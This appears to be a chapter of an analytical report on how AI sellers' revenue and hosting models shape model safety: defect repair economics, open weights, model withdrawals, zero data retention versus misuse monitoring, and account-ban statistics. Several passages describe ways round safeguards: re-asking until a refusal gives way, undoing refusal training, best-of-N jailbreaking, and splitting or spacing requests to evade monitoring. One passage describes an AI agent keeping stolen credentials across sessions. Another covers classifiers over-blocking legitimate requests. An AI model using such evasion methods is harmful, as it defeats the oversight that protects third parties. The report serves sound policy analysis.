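*Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* examines how more frequent releases affected the Firefox web browser. Users didn't experience significantly more bugs after each release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the program crashed sooner after people started using it. Firefox is free and runs on users' own machines, so the study is evidence about the pace of releases, not about how a seller is paid.

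Anthropic sold Fable 5 before fixing a known defect, but the defect was excessive caution. Bricken and colleagues wrote that blocking every topic related to biology and cybersecurity let the company offer the model's other abilities sooner, and they promised to reduce false alarms after the launch. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own services on 6 August, about two months later, and customers on other companies' cloud platforms had to wait longer. During those two months, the imprecise safeguards blocked legitimate requests from paying customers. A company that behaved as the critics predicted would have launched with loose safeguards, and the mistakes would have harmed outsiders instead.

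### Why a host may repair fewer defects

*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) also supports the critics' case. It compares a vendor that hosts its software with one whose customers run the program themselves. The host makes the most profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and then fixing a smaller proportion of them, even though it bears a larger share of the cost of defects. It also earns more than the other vendor, despite spending more on the consequences of defects.

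A simple example, which isn't from the paper, shows how this is possible. Suppose customers run a program themselves, and an unrepaired defect costs the vendor $20,000 in support and the customers $80,000 in interruptions, for a total of $100,000. If the vendor hosts the program instead, one team can deal with each failure for everybody, so the defect costs the vendor $50,000 and the customers $10,000, for a total of $60,000. Customers who expect these losses will pay less for the program, so the vendor bears the total cost in either case. An $80,000 patch is therefore worthwhile when customers run the program but not when the vendor hosts it. The host pays more for the defect's consequences, but by leaving it in place ends up $20,000 better off than the vendor that paid for the patch.

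This result and Choudhary's earlier finding in favour of subscriptions could both be true of one company, if it adds useful features quickly but leaves more of its bugs unrepaired. Choudhary's model measured quality by new features. The later model covers the release date and the proportion of defects the vendor repairs, and its result depends on who bears the cost of those defects. Whether the company's customers are better off overall would depend on how much they value the features and how badly the bugs hurt them.

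The important difference in Choudhary and Zhang's model is that the vendor runs the software. A host that charged a flat fee would bear the same costs when the software failed, so the model doesn't isolate the effect of charging for use. Their result is better evidence against the claim that hosting makes a seller diligent than against per-token billing.

*Patching the Cloud* shows that a host that leaves more defects than a vendor whose customers run the program may still leave fewer than would be socially efficient. The efficient number isn't zero, because some repairs cost more than the losses they prevent. In the example above, spending $80,000 to avoid $60,000 of losses would be wasteful. But if the same defect in an AI model also let criminals take $50,000 from strangers, leaving it alone would cost $110,000 in total. Repair would then be worth the money to society, but the host would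 still save $20,000 by doing nothing unless it had to cover the strangers' losses.

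## The case for putting the weights in customers' hands, and what the seller can still do

Whether customers pay on a continuing basis or for each use, the company that hosts the model makes the safety decisions. A customer that holds the weights can make many of those decisions itself. It can keep a version it has tested, repair a flaw that the seller considers too minor to fix, and process confidential records without sending them to anyone. Supporters of selling or releasing weights argue that this protects customers better than any revenue model could, because it doesn't depend on the seller's motives. But customers who mean harm get the same control, and the seller can then do very little to stop them.

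### What the customer gains

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the case for releasing weights in an open letter in July 2024, when the company released those of its Llama 3.1 models. He wrote that many organisations don't want to depend on a provider that can change a model, alter the terms of use or stop serving them. He also explained that Meta could afford to give the weights away because "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising, so it gives up less by releasing weights than a company that depends on API fees would.

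The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and has nothing to sell, accepts much of the case for open weights. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists several benefits. Customers can run a model privately and adapt it to their own tasks, they pay only for the computing, and no provider can change or retire the model. Users who wanted GPT-4o back in 2025 had to persuade OpenAI to restore it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it.

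Customers who hold the weights can also inspect the model by recording its internal calculations, testing it as often as they like, and retraining it to see what changes. AISI's researchers need weights for some of their safety work. But nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from the billions of numbers that make up its weights. The weights also don't show what data the developer trained on, so a customer looking for the origin of a flaw may still have to ask the developer.

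The benefit of self-repair is easiest to see when a flaw hurts one customer badly. Suppose a model's errors in summarising one hospital's records cost the hospital $300,000 a year. A repair costs $100,000, and the seller earns $50,000 a year from the hospital. A seller that hosts the model and looks only a year ahead won't pay for the repair. The hospital could offer to pay, but if only the seller can change the model, the seller can demand almost $300,000. A hospital that holds the weights can hire any competent firm to make the repair, so competition keeps the price near $100,000.

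The advantage reverses when a flaw does a little damage to many customers. If 20 customers each lose $20,000 a year, the total loss is $400,000, but none of them would pay for a $100,000 repair on their own. A host could make the repair once for everybody. Customers who hold the weights would have to organise and share the bill, and each would be tempted to wait for someone else to pay.

The case for giving customers control of the weights is strong when flaws hurt the customers themselves, but customer control does almost nothing to protect other people. A bank that runs its own model has no more reason to protect strangers than a seller that hosts the model, and a fraudster who has the weights can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

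### How companies earn money from weights

Some developers give away weights to attract customers but restrict the licence so that valuable users have to pay. Mistral AI and Moonshot do this with revenue thresholds. The Canadian company Cohere instead let anyone use the weights of its Command A model, released in March 2025, for non-commercial purposes, but required businesses to buy a licence.

Other companies sell models installed on customers' own computers. Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, now called Z.ai, earned RMB264 million from these installations in 2024, which was 84.5% of its revenue. It kept 66% of that income after direct costs, compared with 3% of its income from cloud services. Zhipu records installation revenue when the customer accepts delivery, and cloud revenue over the life of the contract or as the customer uses the service. So Zhipu has usually earned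 its money from an installed model by the time a flaw appears.

Figures in Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026) show that the company's business had turned around within a year and a half.

| Zhipu | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | RMB191 million | RMB954 million |
| Share from installations on customers' computers | 85% | 14% |
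| Share from API services | 15% | 86% |
| Gross margin on API services | −0.4% | about 25% |

Faster cloud growth explains only part of the change. Revenue from installed general-purpose models also fell by 54.6%, to RMB67 million, according to *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%* (Li, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Zhipu described its path as a move from selling models to selling calls to them, then subscriptions, then finished tasks. It kept releasing weights during this period, including those of GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Zhipu is thus an open-weight developer that earns most of its money from hosting, which gives it much stronger reasons to look after the model on its own service than to look after copies elsewhere.

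Moonshot sells hosted access first and releases the weights shortly afterwards. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot kept to that date, so anyone who wanted K3.1 Pro had to use its service for 12 days. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that other organisations could then run the model independently.

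A developer short of processors may lose little by giving up its monopoly on running its model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) suggested in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's own machines and help the company compete with American developers.

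This strategy weakens the developer's incentive to repair the model, because rival hosts share the benefit. Suppose a repair costs $500,000 and protects $1 million of income across all the companies that host a model. A developer with 30% of that income would protect only $300,000 of its own, so it would not make the repair, whereas a sole host would. If the developer's licence also entitled it to 30% of the other hosts' income, the repair would protect $510,000 for the developer, slightly more than it cost. Licence fees from large hosts can therefore improve safety, even though their purpose is to raise revenue.

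### What a support contract restores

A paid support contract gives the seller of weights a continuing income to protect. Suppose a company has sold licences to 40 customers for a single payment each, and each customer also pays $100,000 a year for support. If an unrepaired flaw would stop 10% of them from renewing, the company would lose $400,000 a year, so a $250,000 repair is worthwhile.

How many customers buy support matters more than whether the seller offers it. With the same figures, the repair pays only if more than 25 customers have support contracts. If just 15 do, the flaw costs the seller $150,000 a year, and a seller that looks one year ahead leaves it in place. Even if the seller repairs the flaw, it may give the corrected weights only to customers who pay for support.

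A contract can add a penalty for slow repairs, which raises L, the liability the seller avoids by acting. A warranty has a similar effect for a limited time, and it needn't cost much. Zhipu set aside RMB12 million for warranties in 2024, about 4% of its revenue. Both mostly lead sellers to repair faults that customers notice and report. A customer that uses a model to write fraudulent emails won't report that the safeguards are too weak.

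A monthly licence fee with no duty of maintenance, like the one Black Forest Labs charges, gives the seller a weaker incentive to fix flaws. A serious flaw might lead customers to cancel, but if the company expects to sell them the next version, the flaw can even help sales.

### What remains of monitoring and repair

AISI points out that monitoring, filters and bans depend on control over access, so no developer can apply them to every copy of a public model. A third-party host such as Together AI can still monitor its own customers, but an abuser can move to a more careless host or buy the hardware.

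The developer can do some of the safety work in advance. Before releasing the weights of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that use a security flaw) and reduced that ability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had cut hacking data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account unusually frank for a product launch.

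Moonshot earned nothing directly from this work, and the work made its product less capable. That counts against the idea that a company will neglect safety if it gives the weights away. A developer that knows it can never recall a model has a stronger reason to be careful before release than one that expects to fix problems later. Moonshot also hosted the model for 12 days before releasing the weights, which gave it a last chance to watch customers use the model and delay the release if something went wrong.

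Whether the precaution lasts depends on how the developer made it. Training a model to refuse requests leaves the underlying skill in place, and AISI warns that people with the weights can often undo such training easily. Removing the skill should hold up better, because someone would have to teach it to the model again. Many open-weight models lack even the weaker protection. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

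After release, the developer can repair a model only by publishing a corrected file and hoping that people install it, much as Google depends on phone makers to pass on Android updates. Each customer with a private copy has to decide whether to update, test the new version, and accept the risk that something will break. Being able to keep an old version is a large part of the case for holding weights, but customers who do so also keep its flaws.

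A developer's correction is harder to apply when the customer has trained the model on its own data. Installing the corrected model would erase the customer's work. The customer can instead add the developer's weight changes to its own version, but the correction and the customer's training may alter the same weights, so the correction may fail or damage what the customer added. Repeating the customer's training on the corrected model is safer, but it costs money and requires the customer to have kept its data.

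People also build new models on derived ones. If half the maintainers in each generation adopt a correction from the model they built on, it reaches half of the first generation of derived models, a quarter of the second and an eighth of the third. These shares are hypothetical, as nobody appears to have measured how quickly corrected weights spread. Some maintainers will refuse a correction because they trained their version to remove the safeguard that the developer is trying to fix.

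### Gemma and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Google's Gemma is a family of open-weight models that Google also offered through its own services, including AI Studio, a website for developers. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in autumn 2025, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google representative about Gemma's false child abuse allegations against her and the conservative activist Robby Starbuck. She then found that Gemma also invented links to news articles when asked about her, according to *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

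Blackburn published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on 31 October. Hours later, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, found the company vague about its reasons but thought the letter was the likely cause. Google said that people who weren't developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in a tool meant for developers (quoted in Android Central, *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim*, 2025). Blackburn sent a second letter on 21 November, complaining that Google had failed to respond meaningfully.

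Google gave up very little. Developers could still reach Gemma through an API, as Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reported, and weights that people had already downloaded still worked. AI Studio was free to use, so Google lost almost no sales, while a dispute with Senator Blackburn threatened its reputation and invited regulation. In the rule R + L > C + S, L was large and S was tiny. Blackburn, an outsider whom the model had harmed, got a quick response because she had unusual power to raise L. Google withdrew only a hosted service, so the episode provides little evidence about whether a developer can recall weights.

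Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a better test. Runway, an American AI company, created this image generator with funding from the British company Stability AI and published it in 2022 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A dispute began almost at once over whether Runway had the right to publish it. In *Report: Legal issue(s)*, a public discussion of a request to take the model down, Hugging Face marked the page as subject to a possible intellectual property dispute and asked both companies to explain themselves publicly. The model stayed up for almost two more years.

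IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people had used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make sexual images of children, and that the model may have been trained partly on photographs of real abuse. Runway removed the model's page in August 2024. The article's headline leaves the reason as a question, so it would be unwise to treat the removal as a proven safety decision, but it does show what happens when a developer withdraws the original copy of a popular model.

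Software that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working. In aki0327's *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user asked for help and another pointed to a page on the same website with the same content. That page, Hugging Face's *SD v1.5*, showed 3.77 million downloads in an early snapshot and 2.36 million in a later one. The number can fall because it counts only recent downloads. Automated programs make many of those downloads, so the count doesn't translate into millions of people, but it still shows heavy use of a model that its developer had taken down.

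Other copies appeared. ZXC172, in *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, described one as an archive made because Runway had removed the original, and DeepInfra has listed the model on its commercial hosting service. The removal caused more trouble for derived models than for people looking for the weights. At the end of September, the sample code for Hyper-SD, which ByteDance had built on Stable Diffusion, still pointed to the missing page. CaioXapelaum (2024), in *Update SD1.5 code samples as runawayml/stable-diffusion-v-1-5 is deprecated*, proposed changing two lines of the code so that both pointed to a copy.

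The model's licence already included a request that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, but Runway had no practical way to enforce this against people it couldn't identify. Hugging Face could have done more by deleting the copies on its own website, which would have made the model harder for casual users to find. So after a release, it is mainly the websites that distribute a model and the companies that host it that can restrict it, and they may not agree with the developer's reasons for withdrawing it.

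### How long a host's control lasts

Supporters of open weights reply that if an open-weight model soon matches every hosted one, a host that bans an abuser or withdraws a dangerous version gains only a short delay. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) applied this reasoning to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, arguing that open-weight progress had made the debate about restricting such models moot.

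The length of the delay depends on what is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took the best open-weight model's score on a general index and counted how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached it. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

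This kind of lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. If developers released an equally competitive model every 90 days, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109. Estimates made on a release day therefore understate the usual lag.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where hosts worry most about misuse. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model for such work. AISI's tests of earlier models found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public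 questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
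| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |

A delay of half a year is worth having. If a host's monitoring prevents $10 million of harm a month, six months of it prevents $60 million, even if every abuser then switches to an open-weight model. AISI also values the delay because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. The open-weight models that arrive later are still dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

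The reply is also partly circular when an open-weight developer uses it. Releasing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already free to download, but some developer has to release the first. K3.1 Pro was the first at its level, well ahead of Ergo's 323 points, so Moonshot could not have defended the release by pointing to an equal model with public weights. And the argument applies only to misuse. If a hospital depends on a hosted model and the provider leaves a flaw unrepaired, a rival's public weights don't help the hospital unless it is willing to pay to switch.

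## Whether enterprise customers' privacy demands weaken misuse monitoring

A host can use its lead over open-weight models to catch abusers only if it can see what its customers do. Large organisations often negotiate zero data retention (ZDR), which stops the host from storing their prompts and outputs. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew ZDR for its strongest models, while OpenAI kept it. Within three months, Anthropic was offering ZDR again to eligible customers.

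### Misuse that no single request reveals

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a user who asks a model about a weakness in a company's software, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. In a later conversation, the same user asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either question could come from a system administrator, but together they look like preparation for an attack.

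Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning an attack, and attackers send a certain kind of ambiguous request three times as often as honest customers do. Each such request triples the odds that its sender is an attacker. After one request the odds are only about 3 in 10,000, so a seller that banned people on that basis would almost always be wrong. Ten requests multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, and make an attack about six times as likely as an innocent explanation. (This treats the requests as independent, but real ones overlap, so a real system would need more of them.) A seller that discards each request after checking it starts from 1 in 10,000 every time.

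Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, 300 of them give the attacker a 95% chance. This is a weaker argument for storing text than it seems, because even under its older ZDR terms Anthropic kept the results of its safety classifiers, so it could presumably have noticed 300 blocked requests from one account without storing their text. Anthropic needs the text more when every request looks harmless enough to pass, or when the attacker divides the work among several accounts. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents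 and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

### Why regulated customers want nothing stored

Banks, hospitals and law firms have legitimate reasons to refuse data retention. They handle privileged legal documents, non-public financial information and drug-safety reports, and strict rules govern who may see them. A company that lets Anthropic store such material also has to tell its own customers about the new data vendor and rewrite contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. In Europe, data protection law makes it even harder for companies to approve storage by an AI provider.

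A thief or a court can still get data that a seller stores, even if the seller promises not to train on it. In 2025 a court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never held their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, uses the case to explain why a bank or hospital is better protected by a seller that never holds its data than by one that only agrees not to train on it.

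In the rule R + L > C + S, ZDR raises C, the cost of finding misuse, because the seller has less data to search. Refusing ZDR raises S, the lost sales, because some customers will buy elsewhere.

### June to September 2026

Anthropic had been considering the change for months. It finished an internal report on 29 March about how different retention policies could improve its safeguards, and by early May it was running a major project on retention for future models.

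On 9 June Anthropic began requiring that conversations with Claude Fable 5 and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 be stored for 30 days on every platform that offered the models. The rule overrode existing zero-data-retention (ZDR) terms, so customers with ZDR could keep it for older models but had to switch retention on in any workspace that used the new ones. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did.

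Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, also declined because it didn't want to expose its private test questions.

In a risk report in August, Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". The concern about competitors describes a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose retention saves each of two sellers $20 million a year in expected liability, and each has customers worth $50 million a year who will switch if only the other seller offers zero data retention (ZDR). If both require retention, those customers stay and each seller gains $20 million. But if one seller drops the rule, it gives up that $20 million and gains $50 million from its rival's customers. If its rival has already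 dropped the rule, a seller that keeps it saves $20 million but loses $50 million. Each seller therefore does better without the rule, whatever the other does. They could avoid this by agreeing on a common rule, though antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

Anthropic adopted the rule anyway and kept it for 12 weeks without a general exemption. That summer's sales can't explain the decision, as with its biology safeguards, but conviction or fear of a costly attack could.

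OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 19 August that it would keep zero data retention (ZDR) for eligible API customers. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests without letting staff read them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) said, without naming a competitor, that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to accept retention. The Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

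The next day Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that the company had been developing something similar with more than 100 customers. According to The Stack, a technology news site, he thought the two companies had reached "the same conclusion - and the same solution". Working with that many customers takes longer than a day, so Anthropic can't have begun the work in response to OpenAI's preview. The preview may still have affected when Anthropic announced its system and what it offered in the meantime.

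Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, together with Fable 5.1. EFS wasn't ready yet, so eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR) until it was.

### How the two designs work

Under both designs, the model still has to read a prompt to answer it. The service then puts a copy of the exchange in storage that the customer controls, instead of discarding it as ordinary ZDR does. The seller's software searches recent exchanges for suspicious patterns and produces an alert if it finds one. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the copy itself, encrypted with a key that only the customer holds.

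The designs differ most in who receives the alert. OpenAI receives the category and severity of the suspected activity, but none of the conversation text. It uses these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer receives the full alert and can look up the conversations in its own records. Anthropic's system sends its flags to the customer. In the version Anthropic later released, a flag is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses. The customer's security team then reads the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026).

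| | Anthropic's June rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Anthropic's storage | The customer's storage, or OpenAI's | The customer's cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic, or the customer on request | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| What the seller's staff learn | The contents of flagged conversations | The alert's category and severity | What the customer reports |
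| Who reads flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer | The customer |
| Who can suspend the account | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The last row needs some qualification. Anthropic said of the interim ZDR arrangement that its usage policy and enforcement systems still applied to all traffic, and its EFS announcement does not transfer the power to suspend accounts to customers. But one customer quoted in the announcement praised the design for giving it control over what happens after a flag. Anthropic can suspend an account under EFS, but it may have less information to base that decision on.

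Customer-held keys also protect less than they appear to. The monitoring software has to decrypt the text to search it, so the customer relies on the seller's assurance that only software ever decrypts and searches it. As of August, neither company had explained in detail how this worked or published an independent audit. One way to make such assurances checkable is remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what program a distant computer is running. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends methods of this kind in the abstract of a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, but lists appeals, security incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties.

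Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* raises a different problem, the length of time that monitoring covers. Anthropic argued that it needed data for "a meaningful period of time" but never showed why that meant 30 days, and it didn't disclose how far back the new system checks. An attacker who spaces requests further apart than the period it covers would be as hard to catch as under ordinary zero data retention (ZDR).

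### When the customer is the misuser

A thief who steals an employee's credentials harms the customer as well as outsiders, so both seller and customer have a commercial reason to look for stolen accounts. The customer also wants to catch employees who use its account for private fraud. Its security team knows better than any reviewer at Anthropic what normal work looks like there, so it makes sense to send that team the alert in both cases. But if the customer's own managers are behind the misuse, the alert warns the people responsible.

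Anthropic's June rule handled this case best. Its reviewers could open a flagged conversation without asking the customer for anything.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI still gets the alert whether or not the customer wants it to, but it has to act without reading the conversations. In the earlier hypothetical, a customer worth $100,000 a year costs outsiders $1 million through misuse, and one suspect in five is a real abuser. A seller that could investigate had a financial reason to act if it bore at least 20% of the harm. A seller that can't read the conversations would have to suspend all five suspects to stop the one abuser, at a cost of $500,000, so it would have a financial reason to act only if it bore at least half the harm.

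Appeals reduce that problem. OpenAI lets customers share their records to clear themselves, so the four honest companies can do that, and the fifth has to explain why it refuses. This works only if the records are hard to falsify, but in one version of the design the suspected customer controls where they are stored.

EFS relies more heavily on the customer's honesty. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement what happens if a customer ignores a flag or falsely reports that it was a mistake. Classifiers still check each request, so a dishonest company can't simply ask for a working cyberattack, but it can split the attack into requests that pass, as ZDR customers always could.

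Anthropic's *API and data retention* says the company may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, even for customers with ZDR. If that applies to conversations flagged by the new system, Anthropic could hold evidence against a dishonest customer after all. But keeping this data is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's promise to keep no copy once the data has reached the customer's storage, and the evidence would be of little use if no employee may look at it.

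On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's systems. Anthropic therefore depends on the provider to monitor for misuse, and the provider has its own reasons to keep a large customer.

This matters less if dishonest companies rarely get these terms. Both sellers approve customers individually, and a criminal would find it easier to open consumer accounts under false names than to pose as a bank and negotiate a contract. Approval is less effective against an established business whose ordinary work harms outsiders, because that business can apply under its real identity. Anthropic also lets some companies that build products on Claude extend ZDR to their own business customers, whom Anthropic knows less well.

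### What had shipped by December

Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. By then it was available on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft still to come. OpenAI had planned to start introducing Private Safety Processing and publish a technical paper in September, but it isn't clear whether the company had done either by early December.

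The 30-day rule remained the default for Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic added the 5.2 models to its *Covered Models* list on 9 November. It still offered what it now calls "Legacy ZDR", which stores nothing, for its other models. For the six models on the list, a customer needed either EFS or Anthropic's express permission. The interim ZDR offer covered the use of the three Fable models in customers' internal business applications, and Anthropic could withdraw it if someone misused it.

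Customers who choose EFS can't use Anthropic's batch processing, a way of submitting many jobs at once, or its hosted agents. Anthropic doesn't charge for the safeguards themselves, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and have to find staff to handle the alerts.

### Whether customers' money loosened the safeguard

Enterprise customers' privacy demands weakened misuse monitoring between 1 September and 23 November. Anthropic had called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". It then gave eligible customers nearly 12 weeks of access to the same class of model with zero data retention, before EFS, the replacement, was ready. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* lists data retention alongside price as a customer complaint that the company had addressed. The commercial reason for allowing zero data retention before EFS was ready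 is obvious, but it's hard to find a safety reason.

Evidence from Anthropic's cyber verification programme, which relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, is mixed. Anthropic usually requires data retention for participants so that it can watch for misuse, and on Amazon Bedrock it requires EFS. But it exempts organisations that are already exempt from retention on Fable or Mythos, so they can combine fewer safeguards with zero data retention, which the programme otherwise prevents.

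The permanent system is easier to defend. Before June, ZDR customers were subject only to checks on individual requests, so EFS gives Anthropic's software more to search than their old contracts did. EFS is weaker only compared with the June rule, which did not protect anyone from misuse by customers who refused to accept it.

A safeguard that catches less of each customer's misuse can still catch more in total if more customers accept it. Suppose 100 customers want ZDR, and each causes the same amount of misuse that spans several requests. If 40 of them accept the June rule and it catches 80% of their misuse, it catches 32% of the total. If 90 accept EFS, it needs to catch more than about 36% of their misuse to do better. These numbers are invented, and neither company has published real ones.

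The comparison also depends on what the other 60 customers would have done under the June rule. If they had stayed with older, less capable Claude models, they would have posed less danger, and Anthropic could have kept the rule unchanged. If they had moved to an equally capable OpenAI model, with each request checked separately, Anthropic would have lost their business without making anyone safer. OpenAI's decision to keep ZDR made the second outcome more likely, which strengthened the safety case for a compromise.

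Besides applying pressure, customers helped decide who would hold the data and when a person could look at it. Eight members of a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks spent months on these questions. Their employers have a strong interest in catching thieves and rogue employees, and EFS reflects this. Nobody in those discussions had the same interest in catching a bank that was itself misusing the model. So customers' money probably did pay for a better safeguard against misuse that hurts them. The safeguard against misuse by customers is weaker than the June rule, though stronger than the old ZDR contracts.

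### Subscribers had no such choice

Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for people on its Free, Pro and Max plans, because the company already kept their conversations. OpenAI doesn't offer ZDR on its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans either, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them. People who use these plans also share private information, such as details of their illnesses and marriages, but they have little power to change how it is kept. One subscriber who objects to retention can only cancel, and a company will hardly notice losing $100 a month, whereas a bank can hold back a contract worth millions.

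How long a seller keeps a customer's conversations depends on whether the customer has qualified for an exemption, not on whether it pays by the token or by the month. Two companies can pay the same token prices for the same model while one has zero data retention (ZDR) and the other has its conversations stored for 30 days. The seller can therefore investigate a fraudster with an ordinary subscription more easily than one inside an approved company, even though a fraudster could do far more damage through the company's account.

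## Whether sellers turn away customers who pay to misuse a model

A seller that finds a customer misusing its model must decide whether to give up that customer's money. AI companies publish a good deal about the accounts they close, but almost nothing about what those accounts were worth. The most useful evidence therefore comes from a few cases where outsiders could see how much money a company stood to lose.

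### Counts and case reports

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025.

Anthropic doesn't divide its account bans by reason or say how many of the banned accounts were paying. It bans people for using Claude from countries where it doesn't sell, as well as for harmful use, so a student in Shanghai who wanted help with an essay may count the same as a fraudster. The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of the number of people banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and an abuser who opens a new account after every ban adds to the total each time.

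Users appealed 398,000 of the bans in early 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11% of those appealed. In the second half of 2024, it reversed 1,500 out of 36,000, or about 4% (Anthropic, 2025). Either the company now bans more innocent people or its reviewers have become more lenient.

None of these figures shows how many abusive accounts the company missed. Suppose two sellers each ban a million accounts, but the first had 1.1 million abusive accounts and the second had 10 million. They would publish the same count, although the first caught 91% and the second 10%. Independent reports from fraud victims and the police could help estimate the share caught. If a seller had already banned 600 of 1,000 abusive accounts reported this way, it would probably be catching about 60%, so a million bans would imply roughly 670,000 missed accounts. This assumes that the reported accounts are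 typical, which they may not be, but even a rough estimate would be more informative than the number of bans.

Companies also publish case studies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, other frauds and several covert influence operations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on Google's customer traffic and on the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins at other companies. Google can therefore learn about some misuse from the victims, including misuse that its own monitoring missed.

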